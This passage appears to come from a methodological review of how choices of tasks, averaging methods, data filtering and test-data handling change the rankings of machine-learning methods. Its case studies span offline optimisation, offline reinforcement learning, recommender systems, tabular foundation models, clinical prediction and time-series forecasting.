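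Dao and colleagues kept the ChEMBL task, but their results support the decision to drop it. Five of their eleven unmodified methods score exactly 0.633 with a standard deviation of 0.000, and the rest score between 0.634 and 0.659. All eleven appear to improve on the best visible molecule, which scores 0.605. Methods this different are unlikely to find equally good molecules. Perhaps they return strings that do not describe a valid molecule, and the random forest gives all such strings the same prediction, but this is a guess.

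**NAS.** Each method returns 128 networks in each of eight runs, and the oracle trains every network for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). This amounts to 1,024 networks per method, or more than 22,000 for the 22 methods that Tan and colleagues compared. Trabucco and colleagues ran all their experiments within 96 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, so the computation is feasible for a well-equipped group, but it more than doubles with 22 methods.

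An author can decide to drop a task because it needs too much compute or has bugs before seeing any results. Dropping a task because methods score similarly on it requires seeing the scores first, which can lead to a choice that favours some methods even if nobody intends it.

### Recomputing the ranking

The Design-Bench paper has a table of each method's best-design score on all eight tasks, so anyone can recompute the averages for other sets of tasks. In this table, Grad. Mean and Grad. Min are the two versions of gradient ascent that use five surrogates.

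| Method | All eight tasks | Without Hopper | Five usual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMs | 0.898 | 0.732 | 0.807 |
| Grad. Mean | 0.767 | 0.650 | 0.693 |
| Grad. Min | 0.748 | 0.656 | 0.701 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.713 |
| CMA-ES | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| CbAS | 0.643 | 0.715 | 0.770 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.637 | 0.580 | 0.664 |
| CbAS with autofocusing | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
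| MINs | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.671 |
| REINFORCE | 0.146 | 0.170 | 0.584 |

Over all eight tasks, COMs lead by a wide margin and Grad. Mean comes second. Without Hopper, Bayesian optimisation leads and Grad. Mean drops to sixth. On the five usual tasks, COMs and CMA-ES are almost level, and Bayesian optimisation is fifth.

With Hopper excluded, Bayesian optimisation's lead depends on its NAS score of 1.079. If NAS is excluded too, leaving the six tasks that Dao and colleagues used, it averages 0.694 and comes third, behind COMs (0.778) and CbAS (0.720). Even with NAS included, its lead over COMs is only 0.017, about one standard error given the variation between runs. On the five usual tasks, the noise in CMA-ES's Ant score alone adds a standard error of about 0.05 to its average, so a gap of 0.002 is meaningless.

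Mean rank is another common way of averaging. Researchers rank the methods on each task, then average each method's ranks. This gives every task equal weight and removes the effect of extreme scores, but it ignores the size of the differences. A method can lose as many places by scoring 0.004 lower on D'Kitty as by scoring 0.4 lower on Ant.

The mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. On the five usual tasks, plain gradient ascent and CbAS tie with a mean rank of 5.0. Without the two ensemble versions of gradient ascent, plain gradient ascent would have a mean rank of 3.8 and CbAS 4.3. The ensembles usually do well where plain gradient ascent does well, so they worsen its rank on its best tasks.

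The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Trabucco and colleagues plot it, along with the median and the ordinary mean, over all runs and tasks. The results below come from applying the interquartile mean to the task averages instead. A smaller mean rank is better.

| Tasks | Highest mean score | Best mean rank | Highest interquartile mean |
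|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | COMs 0.898, Grad. Mean 0.767 | COMs 3.3, Grad. Min 4.5 | COMs 0.814, CMA-ES 0.738 |
| Without Hopper | Bayesian optimisation 0.749, COMs 0.732 | COMs 3.6, Grad. Min 4.7 | CMA-ES 0.774, COMs 0.760 |
| Five usual tasks | COMs 0.807, CMA-ES 0.805 | COMs 3.2, CMA-ES and Grad. Min 4.8 | COMs 0.881, CbAS with autofocusing 0.814 |

Without the Hopper task, a different method comes first under each kind of average. Bayesian optimisation has the highest mean score but is only sixth by mean rank, because it is last on both TF Bind 8 and Superconductor.

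The interquartile mean resists outliers such as the 2.056 on Hopper. But when scores vary more between tasks than between runs, it mostly discards whole tasks, and different ones for each method, so the methods are no longer compared on the same problems. Over all eight tasks, it drops Superconductor, NAS, TF Bind 8 and Hopper for COMs, but NAS, Ant, TF Bind 8 and Hopper for Grad. Mean.

Mean score and mean rank disagree most in the results from Tan and colleagues. CMA-ES has the highest mean score of their 22 methods, 0.897 against 0.816 for their own method with the ListNet loss. By mean rank it is ninth, with 11.4 against 2.2 for their method. One score, 1.712 on Ant, accounts for the difference. Mean rank is the more sensible summary here, since CMA-ES is below the middle of the table on D'Kitty and Superconductor.

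In the slides for their conference talk, Trabucco and colleagues conclude that no single method works in all domains. That holds up well under every average: COMs are eighth of ten on Superconductor, and CMA-ES is ninth on both ChEMBL and D'Kitty. Their conclusion that nearly all methods fail on high-dimensional tasks is less secure, because it relies largely on Hopper, which has 5,126 variables. None of the other continuous tasks has more than 86.

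### Averages of improvements

Averaging can also mislead when a paper compares each method with an improved version of itself. Dao and colleagues added a training penalty called BOSS to eleven methods on six tasks. The penalty discourages surrogates whose predictions change a lot when their weights change slightly. They report that it improves performance by about 2.08% on average.

The percentages are differences between min–max normalised scores, multiplied by 100. The score for CMA-ES on Ant rises from 1.915 to 2.009, so the listed gain is 9.4%, although the increase is 4.9% of the original score. The standard deviations are 0.909 and 1.540, so the difference could easily be noise.

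The average of 2.08 covers only the 56 comparisons in which the score rose. Over all 66, including seven with no change and three with a fall, the average gain is 1.75. More than a quarter of the total gain comes from one entry, REINFORCE on TF Bind 10, which goes from 0.664 to 0.964. No other method on that task, with or without BOSS, scores above 0.692. Without this entry, the average is 1.32. BOSS may well help, since nearly all the changes are increases, but the gains are about half the size of the typical variation between runs.

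### What the raw scores reveal

The recomputed rankings use the normalised scores printed in the Design-Bench paper, some of which are wrong. The preprint also has a table of raw scores for every task except Hopper. Min–max normalisation is linear, so normalising an average gives the same result as averaging the normalised scores, and the two tables should agree exactly.

They mostly do. The main exceptions outside ChEMBL are the three miscopied MINs scores and two COMs scores. The following table compares them with results from two later papers that reran the methods.

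| Method and task | Normalised score as printed | Implied by the raw score | Dao and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINs, Superconductor | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.461 | 0.464 |
| MINs, Ant | 0.445 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| MINs, D'Kitty | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| COMs, TF Bind 8 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| COMs, TF Bind 10 | 0.730 | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

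The later results agree with the raw scores in all five cases, so the normalised scores are almost certainly wrong. The published conference version may have corrected them.

The corrected scores change several rankings. On the five usual tasks, CMA-ES now leads with 0.805, COMs are second with 0.781, and MINs rise from eighth place to share third with CbAS at 0.770. Without Hopper, COMs fall from second to fourth. Over all eight tasks, COMs still lead with 0.882.

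Mean ranks change even more. On the five usual tasks, COMs fall from first place, with a mean rank of 3.2, to sixth, with 5.2. The TF Bind 10 correction contributes most, because it moves COMs from first to ninth on a task where the other methods' scores are very close together.

The ChEMBL scores cannot be corrected this way, because no single minimum and maximum could produce the normalised scores of both Bayesian optimisation and MINs. Bayesian optimisation has the lowest raw score of the ten methods, 30,070, but a normalised score of 0.596, while MINs have a higher raw score, 42,733, and a normalised score of 0.000.

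The median scores on ChEMBL have a similar problem. Nine of the ten methods have medians between −1.82 and −1.74. The random forest can't predict a value below the lowest hidden score, just as it can't exceed the highest, so those nine medians must be on a different scale.

The choice of ChEMBL scores can change which method ranks first. Replacing only the printed ChEMBL scores with those of Dao and colleagues raises CMA-ES's score on that task from 0.085 to 0.633. Its average over the seven tasks without Hopper then rises from 0.728 to 0.806, ahead of Bayesian optimisation at 0.758.

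## Restricting the training data in other kinds of benchmark

Builders of offline optimisation benchmarks withhold the best records from the training data so that the methods have better ones left to find. In most other fields, researchers cut the data for different reasons, dropping records that look poor, people with too little recorded activity, or tables too large for one of the models.

Such a cut can make the task easier or harder for every method, which changes the scores but not their order, or it can help one method more than another. Suppose method A leads method B, with scores a and b. If a filter adds Δa to A's score and Δb to B's, the order flips only when Δb − Δa is greater than a − b. A filter can therefore raise every score a lot without changing the order, or reverse two nearly level methods while barely changing their scores.

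### Imitating only the best runs

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from recorded runs. Many researchers test offline methods on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots and mazes. D4RL scales scores so that 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

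The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which ignores the rewards and trains the policy to repeat the recorded actions. It copies poor runs as faithfully as good ones, so researchers often filter the runs first. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as a weighted loss, the sum over all recorded steps of

w · ‖π(s) − a‖,

where s is the situation, a the recorded action and π(s) the policy's action. The weight w is 1 if the total reward reaches a threshold b, and 0 otherwise. Researchers choose b so that x% of the data remain, and with x = 10 the policy imitates only the best tenth. A Design-Bench cut-off does the opposite and keeps the worst records. The filter is also part of one method here, so the competing methods still train on everything.

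In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether their Decision Transformer, which generates actions to match a requested total reward, did more than imitate the best part of its training data. On D4RL, behaviour cloning on only the best tenth of the data did about as well.

The results of later comparisons depend on what the recordings contain. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares filtered cloning with two methods that train on all the runs. RvS gives the policy the desired reward as an extra input and sets it high at test time. CWBC also gives good runs more weight and adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to the data. The scores are averages over three simulated robots in D4RL.

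| Recordings | Filtered cloning | RvS | CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| from a half-trained policy | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| everything recorded while training that policy | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| half-trained policy mixed with an expert | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 |

Filtered cloning beats RvS on all three kinds of recording. It differs from CWBC by only about 1.5 points in the top and bottom rows, in opposite directions, which is too small to mean much. CWBC's 7.3-point lead in the middle row is more convincing, though it comes from two of the three robots, and the methods are level on the third (40.6 against 40.4). The researchers suggest that when most of the data are poor, even the best tenth contains runs of very different quality, which plain imitation cannot tell apart. However, they took the filtered-cloning scores from an earlier paper, so differences in code may explain part of the gap.

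*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) changed only the filter. It compared behaviour cloning trained on all the recorded runs from physical robots with behaviour cloning trained on only the better runs.

| Task | Share of runs kept | Score with the filter | Score with all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90% | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Slide | 90% | 0.659 | 0.681 |
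| Lift | 90% | 0.784 | 0.823 |
| Pick and place | 90% | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Pick and place | 70% | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Pick and place | 50% | 0.723 | 0.818 |

Filtering lowered the score every time, although each difference is within the spread between trials. On the first three tasks, 90% of the runs had succeeded, so the filter removed few mistakes and also discarded useful data. On pick and place, only half of the runs succeeded, and cloning that half still gave the lowest score. A paper that reports only filtered cloning may therefore understate how well imitation can perform.

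A weak cloning score can also have causes other than the filter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added the goal's location to the policy's input on D4RL's large ant mazes, and cloning without filtering then did much better than in previously published results.

*CORL* (2022) reduces such differences by running cloning on the best N% alongside about eight other methods in one library, mostly with the settings from the original papers. ReBRAC, IQL and AWAC, which all use the rewards to estimate how good each action is, were the most competitive on average. Filtered cloning remains a useful baseline, but it is not the strongest method across D4RL as a whole.

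The D4RL datasets have also changed. The maintainers re-released the robot recordings under new version numbers, and scores for the same method on the hopper-medium dataset differ by tens of points between the first version and v2. A filtered-cloning score on one version therefore can't be reliably compared with a rival's score on another, even if both papers name the same dataset and keep the same 10%.

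By late 2025, filtering was used with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) selects the better steps from the recorded data and then trains an offline reinforcement-learning method on them. To find out whether the filter or the learning method produced a gain, researchers would have to run cloning and reinforcement learning, each with and without the filter.

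### Dropping users and items with few interactions

A recommender system uses records of past ratings, purchases or visits to predict which films, products or places a person will like. Many people leave only one or two records, so researchers commonly remove every user and item with fewer than k records. This is called k-core filtering, and k is usually 5 or 10.

Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, examined 517 papers and found that 39% did not explain how they prepared their data. Of the steps described in the other papers, 28.1% were minimum counts for users and 25.3% were minimum counts for items.

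The result of this rule depends on whether users or films are filtered first. Suppose k is 5, and someone has rated exactly five films, one of which nobody else has rated. Filtering films first removes that film, which leaves the user with four ratings, so the user is removed too. Filtering users first keeps the user. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) measured the effect on an Amazon dataset, where swapping the two steps changed the number of users by about 22,000.

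Repeating the item and user filters until no more users or items drop out gives the same result whichever filter runs first. Strictly speaking, only this repeated procedure gives a k-core, but Mancino and colleagues found that papers almost never report using it. *From Variability to Stability* (2024) points out the difference and chooses a single pass, filtering items before users. Two papers that both report "5-core" filtering may therefore have trained on different users.

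Few users survive on sparse datasets. Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Revisiting Study of Appropriate Offline Evaluation*, list the number of users before and after filtering:

| Dataset | All users | 5-core | 10-core | Share left at 10-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 6,039 | 6,034 | 99.9% |
| Netflix | 248,873 | 140,075 | 103,286 | 41.5% |
| Yelp | 1,542,657 | 245,368 | 90,211 | 5.8% |
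| Amazon Electronics | 3,510,477 | 150,524 | 13,456 | 0.4% |
| Amazon Toys | 1,151,803 | 15,529 | 828 | 0.07% |

Filtering barely changes MovieLens-1M because its publishers had already removed users with fewer than 20 ratings. On Amazon Toys, a 10-core comparison uses 828 of the more than one million users.

Milder rules can still remove most of the data. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026), a study of an online shop in Bangladesh, requires ten interactions per user but only three per item. This keeps 32.8% of the interactions and 4.2% of the users.

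One reason for filtering is that researchers need several records per person, some for training and some for testing. Joseph Konstan, a founder of MovieLens, gave Beel and Brunel another: new users mostly rated whatever films the sign-up procedure showed them, so their first ratings reflect that procedure as well as their taste.

### Does the order of recommenders survive?

Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, tested the MovieLens rule, which excludes users with fewer than 20 ratings, on a version of the data that still contained those users. Applying the rule removed 42% of the users and 5% of the ratings. The average prediction error of six algorithms fell from 0.86 to 0.84, which made the results look about 2% better, but the algorithms' ranking did not change.

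It is not surprising that the order stayed the same when the error was averaged over ratings, because the light users supply only one rating in twenty. An algorithm that leads among the heavy users would lose its overall lead only if it trailed among the light users by about 19 times as much, in squared error. If every person counted equally, trailing by 1.4 times as much would be enough. But Beel and Brunel also ran the algorithms on the light users alone and got the same order, so a different weighting would not have changed the winner. They expected that harsher filtering and a wider range of algorithms might change it.

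In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Beel, Winter (2025) drew a random sample of 3 million interactions from each of five datasets, then made versions of each sample that left out users with fewer than 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 interactions. Winter trained and tested eleven algorithms on each version and scored them by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of a list of ten.

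On both Amazon datasets and on Gowalla, a record of places that people visited, the same algorithm came first at every threshold. This was User KNN, which recommends what similar users liked. On Yelp it led on the unfiltered data, lost to a matrix-factorisation method at thresholds of 5, 10 and 20, and led again at 50 and 100. MovieLens had three different winners:

- Item KNN, which recommends items similar to those the user already liked, at thresholds of 5, 10 and 20
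- a plain list of the most popular films at 50
- DMF, a neural network, at 100

The top-ranked method therefore stayed the same on three datasets and changed on two. These changes are weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because Winter used default settings throughout and only one split of the data. A bestseller list also beat ten other methods, which suggests that some of those methods needed tuning.

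Part of the rise in scores comes from an easier test, because the filter also applied to the test records. Even random recommendations scored higher on average at thresholds of 50 and 100, although their scores started close to zero. Heavy users have more held-out items, so a random list is more likely to contain one.

Winter's thresholds also remove more users than their nominal values suggest. On MovieLens, a minimum of 20 ratings per user kept 15% of users in Winter's study and 58% in Beel and Brunel's. Most of the gap probably comes from sampling. Winter reduced 33.8 million ratings to 3 million before filtering, so a typical user needed about 225 ratings in the full dataset to have 20 left.

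A second experiment kept the filtered training data but tested on a sample that included light users. The ranking of the methods changed completely. User KNN ranked sixth or lower in 12 of 25 cases, and SimpleX, a more recent method, came first on three datasets, with an average score almost 14 times as high as before.

Winter takes this as a sign that modern algorithms work better for light users, but the software is a more likely cause. Five of the algorithms came from the LensKit library and six from the RecBole library. At every threshold, the five trained RecBole methods have the five highest average scores. Bringing back the difficult users should not multiply any algorithm's score by 14. The libraries may differ in how they treat test users with no training records, though this is a guess.

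Comparisons within RecBole avoid this problem, and they do show a reversal. With a minimum of 5 interactions, the diffusion model DiffRec ranks second of five methods with 0.116, and DMF ranks last with 0.008. With a minimum of 100, DMF ranks third with 0.005 and DiffRec last with 0.002. SimpleX leads throughout. All five methods do worse at 100 than at 5, as expected when the filter removes most of the training data.

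Other work also gives a mixed answer. Sun and colleagues, who developed the testing framework *DaisyRec 2.0* (2022), found that algorithms generally do better with more training data per user. Zhao and colleagues note that this result concerns absolute performance, and they studied the ranking of algorithms instead. According to Winter, they found significantly different rankings at 5-core and 10-core on some datasets, such as the sparse Amazon ones. On those datasets, moving from 5-core to 10-core removes most of the remaining users.

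A stricter rule can also remove whole datasets. *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (2025) has seven datasets left after 10-core filtering but only four after 30-core filtering. It compares the two levels on those four, which is sensible because averaging over seven datasets at one level and four at the other would mix the effect of the filter with differences between the datasets.

### How a filter changes the kind of dataset

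Researchers often explain the ranking of methods by properties of the data, for example that methods using the order of events do best where order matters. Filtering the data can change those properties.

*Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) measures how much the score of SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item, drops when each user's history is shuffled. With 5-core filtering, shuffling lowered the score by 38% on a video game dataset and 32% on a sports goods dataset. When the researchers removed only users with fewer than two interactions, the drops shrank to 6% and 10%. The drops on many other datasets hardly changed. A history of two or three items has little order to learn from, so a benchmark with the looser filter would give SASRec less of an advantage on the video game and sports goods datasets.

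*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applies a 5-core filter to every dataset and then compares algorithms on groups, such as the 20 datasets with the most interactions per user and the 20 with the fewest. Winter's figures show how the filter could affect this grouping. In the unfiltered samples, MovieLens has 11.2 interactions per user and Amazon Toys has 7.4. Removing users with fewer than five interactions raises these figures to 20.5 and 24.5, which reverses the order of the two datasets. A rule about which algorithm suits active users might therefore rest on different datasets if the researchers filtered differently.

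### Limits on the number of rows

In tabular prediction, a model predicts one column of a table, such as whether a customer will leave, from the other columns. For years the strongest methods were ensembles of decision trees, especially gradient-boosted trees, which add small trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on a large number of artificial tables. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the others in one pass, with no further training. The labelled rows have to fit into the input, so each version has a size limit. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives the limits as 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version and 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns for version 2.5.

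A benchmark that includes a model pretrained on artificial tables needs a rule for tables longer than the model can handle. Researchers can shorten these tables, so that every method learns from less data, or leave them out, so that the methods are compared on fewer tasks. Either rule probably favours the pretrained model, because its pretraining should help most when real rows are scarce, and tree ensembles lose rows they could have learned from.

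In a 2022 comparison, Grinsztajn and colleagues cut their training sets to about 10,000 rows, and tree ensembles beat the neural networks of the time. By 2025, results at that size had changed. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark of 51 tables, chosen from 1,053 candidates, with about 25 million training runs. Neural networks such as TabM and RealMLP matched or beat boosted trees on it, as did pretrained models on small data. TabPFN-2.5 later outperformed a wide range of existing methods on the TabArena tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

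The cap did not cause this change of leader, because it stayed at about 10,000 rows while the models improved. Measuring the cap's effect would require comparing the same models on the small tables and on all 51. The result on the small tables cannot show which method is best on the large ones.

*TabPFN-3* (2026) includes results on all 51 TabArena tables, which it describes as having up to 100,000 rows. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) gives the sizes of the same tables as 748 to 150,000 rows. The two figures probably agree, because TabArena trains on two thirds of each table, and two thirds of 150,000 is 100,000. A cap on rows can be ambiguous in the same way. A cap of "at most 10,000 rows" includes a table of 12,000 rows if it counts only training rows, but excludes it if it counts the whole table.

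Size caps can combine with other choices to shrink a benchmark. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses only classification tasks with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and sets some tables aside for use during training, which leaves 21 of TabArena's 51 tables for the test. The paper adds 74 tables from another collection, but at least one of these, a table of wine data, can't separate the methods, because all seven models, from logistic regression to TabPFN, have a perfect score on it. Small, easy tables bring the methods' average scores closer together, which makes a small lead look less important than it might be on harder data.

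### Filtering hospital records

Intensive-care records are full of gaps and impossible values, so clinical researchers filter them before training a model. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) applied eleven filters one at a time and compared each with the unfiltered data. Their main source was MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in the United States.

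Each patient is a grid of seven vital signs over the first 24 hours, or 168 cells. A random forest of 300 trees predicts whether the patient will die in hospital, which about 10% do, and whether intensive care will last more than three days. The filters differ in what they remove:

- Seven of them delete impossible measurements, one for each vital sign. The limits are generous, so a heart rate of 500 stays in the data and a rate of several thousand does not.
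- One fills gaps with a weighted average of the three nearest measurements in time.
- Three remove whole patients: those with ten or more consecutive hours missing for any vital sign, those with at least two consecutive hours in which nothing was recorded, and those with at least 10% of their cells empty or zero.

Deleting impossible values removes very few records but greatly changes the maximum and standard deviation. The heart-rate filter removed 507 of 1,158,296 entries, which lowered the maximum from 9,999,999 to 459 beats per minute and the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4. The median stayed at 86.

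The effect of filtering on the predictions depended on the task. Removing impossible values from all seven vital signs slightly lowered performance in predicting length of stay. Subedar and colleagues would still use this filter, because a sensor error that is more common in one group of patients can help a model on the benchmark but mislead it in a hospital.

Removing whole patients is more doubtful, because gaps in the record are not random. For example, monitoring may stop when a patient goes into surgery or to a scan. Subedar and colleagues compared the average vital signs of patients who died and patients who survived, before and after filtering. Removing patients with many empty cells moved most of the averages in opposite directions for the two groups. The researchers conclude that the filter made the two groups more distinct and mortality easier to predict.

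However, their account of this result is inconsistent. In one place they report that the filter improved the mortality predictions, and in two others that all three patient-removing filters made them worse. They also write that every version of the data was scored on the same patients, which is impossible for a filter that removes patients unless the removed patients are put back for scoring. The filters clearly changed the task, but these conflicting reports do not establish in which direction.

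Subedar and colleagues also propose a warning sign based on McNemar's test, which compares the number of patients that only the filtered model classifies correctly with the number that only the unfiltered model does. They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has fundamentally changed the problem. With about 46,000 hospital admissions, even a small difference in accuracy can meet that threshold. If the two models disagree on 1,100 patients, a split of 615 to 485 is enough, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. The size of the change and the reason for it therefore need separate evidence.

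Subedar and colleagues compared their own data preparation with the widely used MIMIC-Extract, each in its standard form, and found that the two gave comparable performance.

*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports lower scores for predicting mortality than similar studies. The researchers mention differences in data preparation and patient selection as possible reasons. But they also gave deaths, the rarer outcome, more weight in training and did not try other ways to raise the score, such as repeating the rarer cases in the training data, so filtering is only one possible explanation.

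None of this shows a rank reversal, because Subedar and colleagues used a single type of model. A reversal might occur if other models were compared, because the study replaces any value still missing with zero before training. A random forest can learn that a heart rate of zero means "not measured", and may use that to make its predictions. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a fixed weight, so it would treat the zero as an extremely low heart rate. Removing patients with many gaps would then help logistic regression more than the forest, and could put it ahead if the two had performed similarly before.

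## Changing the test data: cleaning, resizing and dropped records

Researchers also prepare the test data, and this can change a ranking even if the training stays the same. A test score is usually an average over records, so removing, relabelling or rescaling some of them changes how much each method's weaknesses affect its score. In several of the cases below, researchers prepared the training data in the same way, which makes it harder to tell which change affected the ranking.

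### Forecast errors on a normalised scale

In long-term forecasting, a model receives a stretch of past values of several series, called channels, and predicts the next 96 to 720 steps. The channels might be the oil temperature and the electrical loads of a power transformer. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, describe the standard procedure. Researchers z-score each channel with the mean and standard deviation of its training part and compute the test error on this scale. The score is the average over channels of

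MSEⱼ / σⱼ²,

where MSEⱼ is the mean squared error on channel j in its original units and σⱼ is the channel's standard deviation in the training data.

Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation can reverse the models' ranking in the original units. Suppose one channel has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Model A has squared errors of 40 and 0.5 on them, and model B has 50 and 0.3. On the normalised scale, B does better, with an average of 0.40 against 0.45 for A. In original units A does better, with an average of 20.25 against 25.15 for B. Dividing by a single number for the whole dataset, as *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) does, avoids the problem because the ratio between two models' errors stays the same.

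Z-scoring stops the channel with the largest values from dominating the error, which is sensible when the channels measure different things. A grid operator who pays for every misjudged megawatt would prefer errors in the original units. *Dualformer* (2026) reports errors in both forms and warns that normalised errors can look deceptively low. The warning concerns the size of the errors, and larger errors in the original units do not by themselves change any ranking.

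Measuring errors in the original units doesn't settle which method is best either. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) does this to compare three transformer networks with three linear models, and concludes that the linear models consistently win on data with drift or no clear pattern. On ETTh2, a set of power-transformer readings, the best linear model has the lower mean absolute error (3.13 against 3.27). The best transformer network has the lower root mean squared error (4.91 against 5.00), although the paper marks this gap as a win for the linear models. The same table gives one network, Informer, a mean absolute error of 7.12 and a root mean squared error of 6.87. At least one of those numbers is wrong, because root mean squared error can never be smaller than mean absolute error on the same forecasts.

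### The discarded last batch

Test code usually processes forecasts in batches, and the last batch is often incomplete. Much forecasting code, starting with Informer's, discards that batch through a setting called "drop last". *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that this prevents a small last batch from counting as much as a full one when the code averages the batch averages. Weighting each batch by its size solves the problem without losing any data.

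Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, a forecasting benchmark, showed what the setting does on ETTh2. The test period has 2,880 steps and each forecast covers 336, which gives 2,545 test windows. The number that the code discards depends only on the batch size. (They give the counts for batches of 32, 64 and 128, and the others follow from the same division.)

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
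|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

FEDformer, a transformer network that works on frequencies, has the lowest error when the batches are small, but PatchTST, a transformer that reads the series in short segments, does best at batch sizes of 64 and above. The ranking therefore depends on batch size, a setting that has nothing to do with forecasting.

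If the batch size affected only the scoring, the table implies that PatchTST's average error on the last 113 windows was (2,545 × 0.4203 − 2,432 × 0.3750) / 113, or about 1.40. The same calculation gives 0.84 for FEDformer. The order flips because these windows are much harder than the rest and PatchTST does far worse on them than FEDformer. PatchTST's implied errors are 1.39 for the last 17 windows and 1.46 for the last 49. Errors this similar suggest that Qiu and colleagues scored the same trained models each time, since retraining would probably have added more noise.

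When the test includes every window, FEDformer leads by only 2%, on one dataset and one horizon. Copying scores between papers is the larger danger. For example, PatchTST with a batch size of 512 would appear 15% better than FEDformer with a batch size of 32.

The setting remained in use after the problem was discovered. When Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 forecasting models in September 2026, five of the more recent projects (FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still dropped the last test batch by default, although the xPatch instructions point readers to separate results without the setting. S-Mamba also has the setting on, but it tests one window at a time and so loses no data.

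Fixing the fault doesn't always change the conclusion. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a forecasting model with about 1,000 parameters, includes a second set of results after the fix, in which the model remains competitive. The fix changes results most on small datasets such as ETTh1 and ETTh2, where one batch is a noticeable share of the test data.

### Which series and horizons go into the test

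Papers that introduce a forecasting model usually report that it outperforms earlier ones. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned five leading models on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks. The models' average ranks by squared error were between 2.93 and 3.21, where 3 is the average expected if all five were equally good. After they added a sixth model of their own, a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ more than chance would allow, gave a p-value of 0.95.

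Yet small changes to the test would have produced a clear winner. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer has an average error of 0.57 and the next-best model 0.71. Nearly all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. Without it, iTransformer and three of the other models have average errors between 0.48 and 0.51. The fifth model, TimeMixer, failed to converge on exchange rates, which pushed its average error over all datasets above 2,400.

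Brigato and colleagues then took six datasets and removed one forecast horizon at a time. TimeXer won when either the 96-step or the 192-step forecasts were removed, DLinear when the 336-step ones were, and iTransformer when the 720-step ones were. DLinear's win is largely due to its odd result at 336 steps. The four averages imply that its error was 0.684 at that horizon but only 0.471 at 720 steps, while the other three models' errors rise steadily with the horizon. Tuning may have gone wrong at 336 steps on one dataset. The retitled journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), still recommends standardised evaluation and statistical tests over ever more complex models.

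Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that most of the usual datasets share strong daily or weekly cycles, which simple statistical models capture about as well as deep networks. Exchange rates have no such cycle, and Ait Yahia and colleagues found that repeating the last known rate gave a lower error at 720 steps (0.810) than a fitted linear model (0.916).

Adding series together before scoring can have a much larger effect. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, used monthly sales from their employer, a marketplace for technical repair work. The firm's own method takes sales from the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the market total, but 17th at forecasting individual customers over the same periods. The total is smooth because customers'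 ups and downs cancel out. In a typical month it moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can forecast a smooth series, so scoring on the total hides the differences between methods.

Splitting the customers into just five groups dropped the firm's method to between 12th and 14th, depending on how the methods were ranked. A similar method showed the same pattern on a public retail sales dataset, coming first on the total and last on the individual series. Each method forecasts a different series at each level, so its input changes along with the test. A filter also affects the customer ranking, which covers 1,887 of 5,779 customers because the firm does not forecast those with less than 13 months of history.

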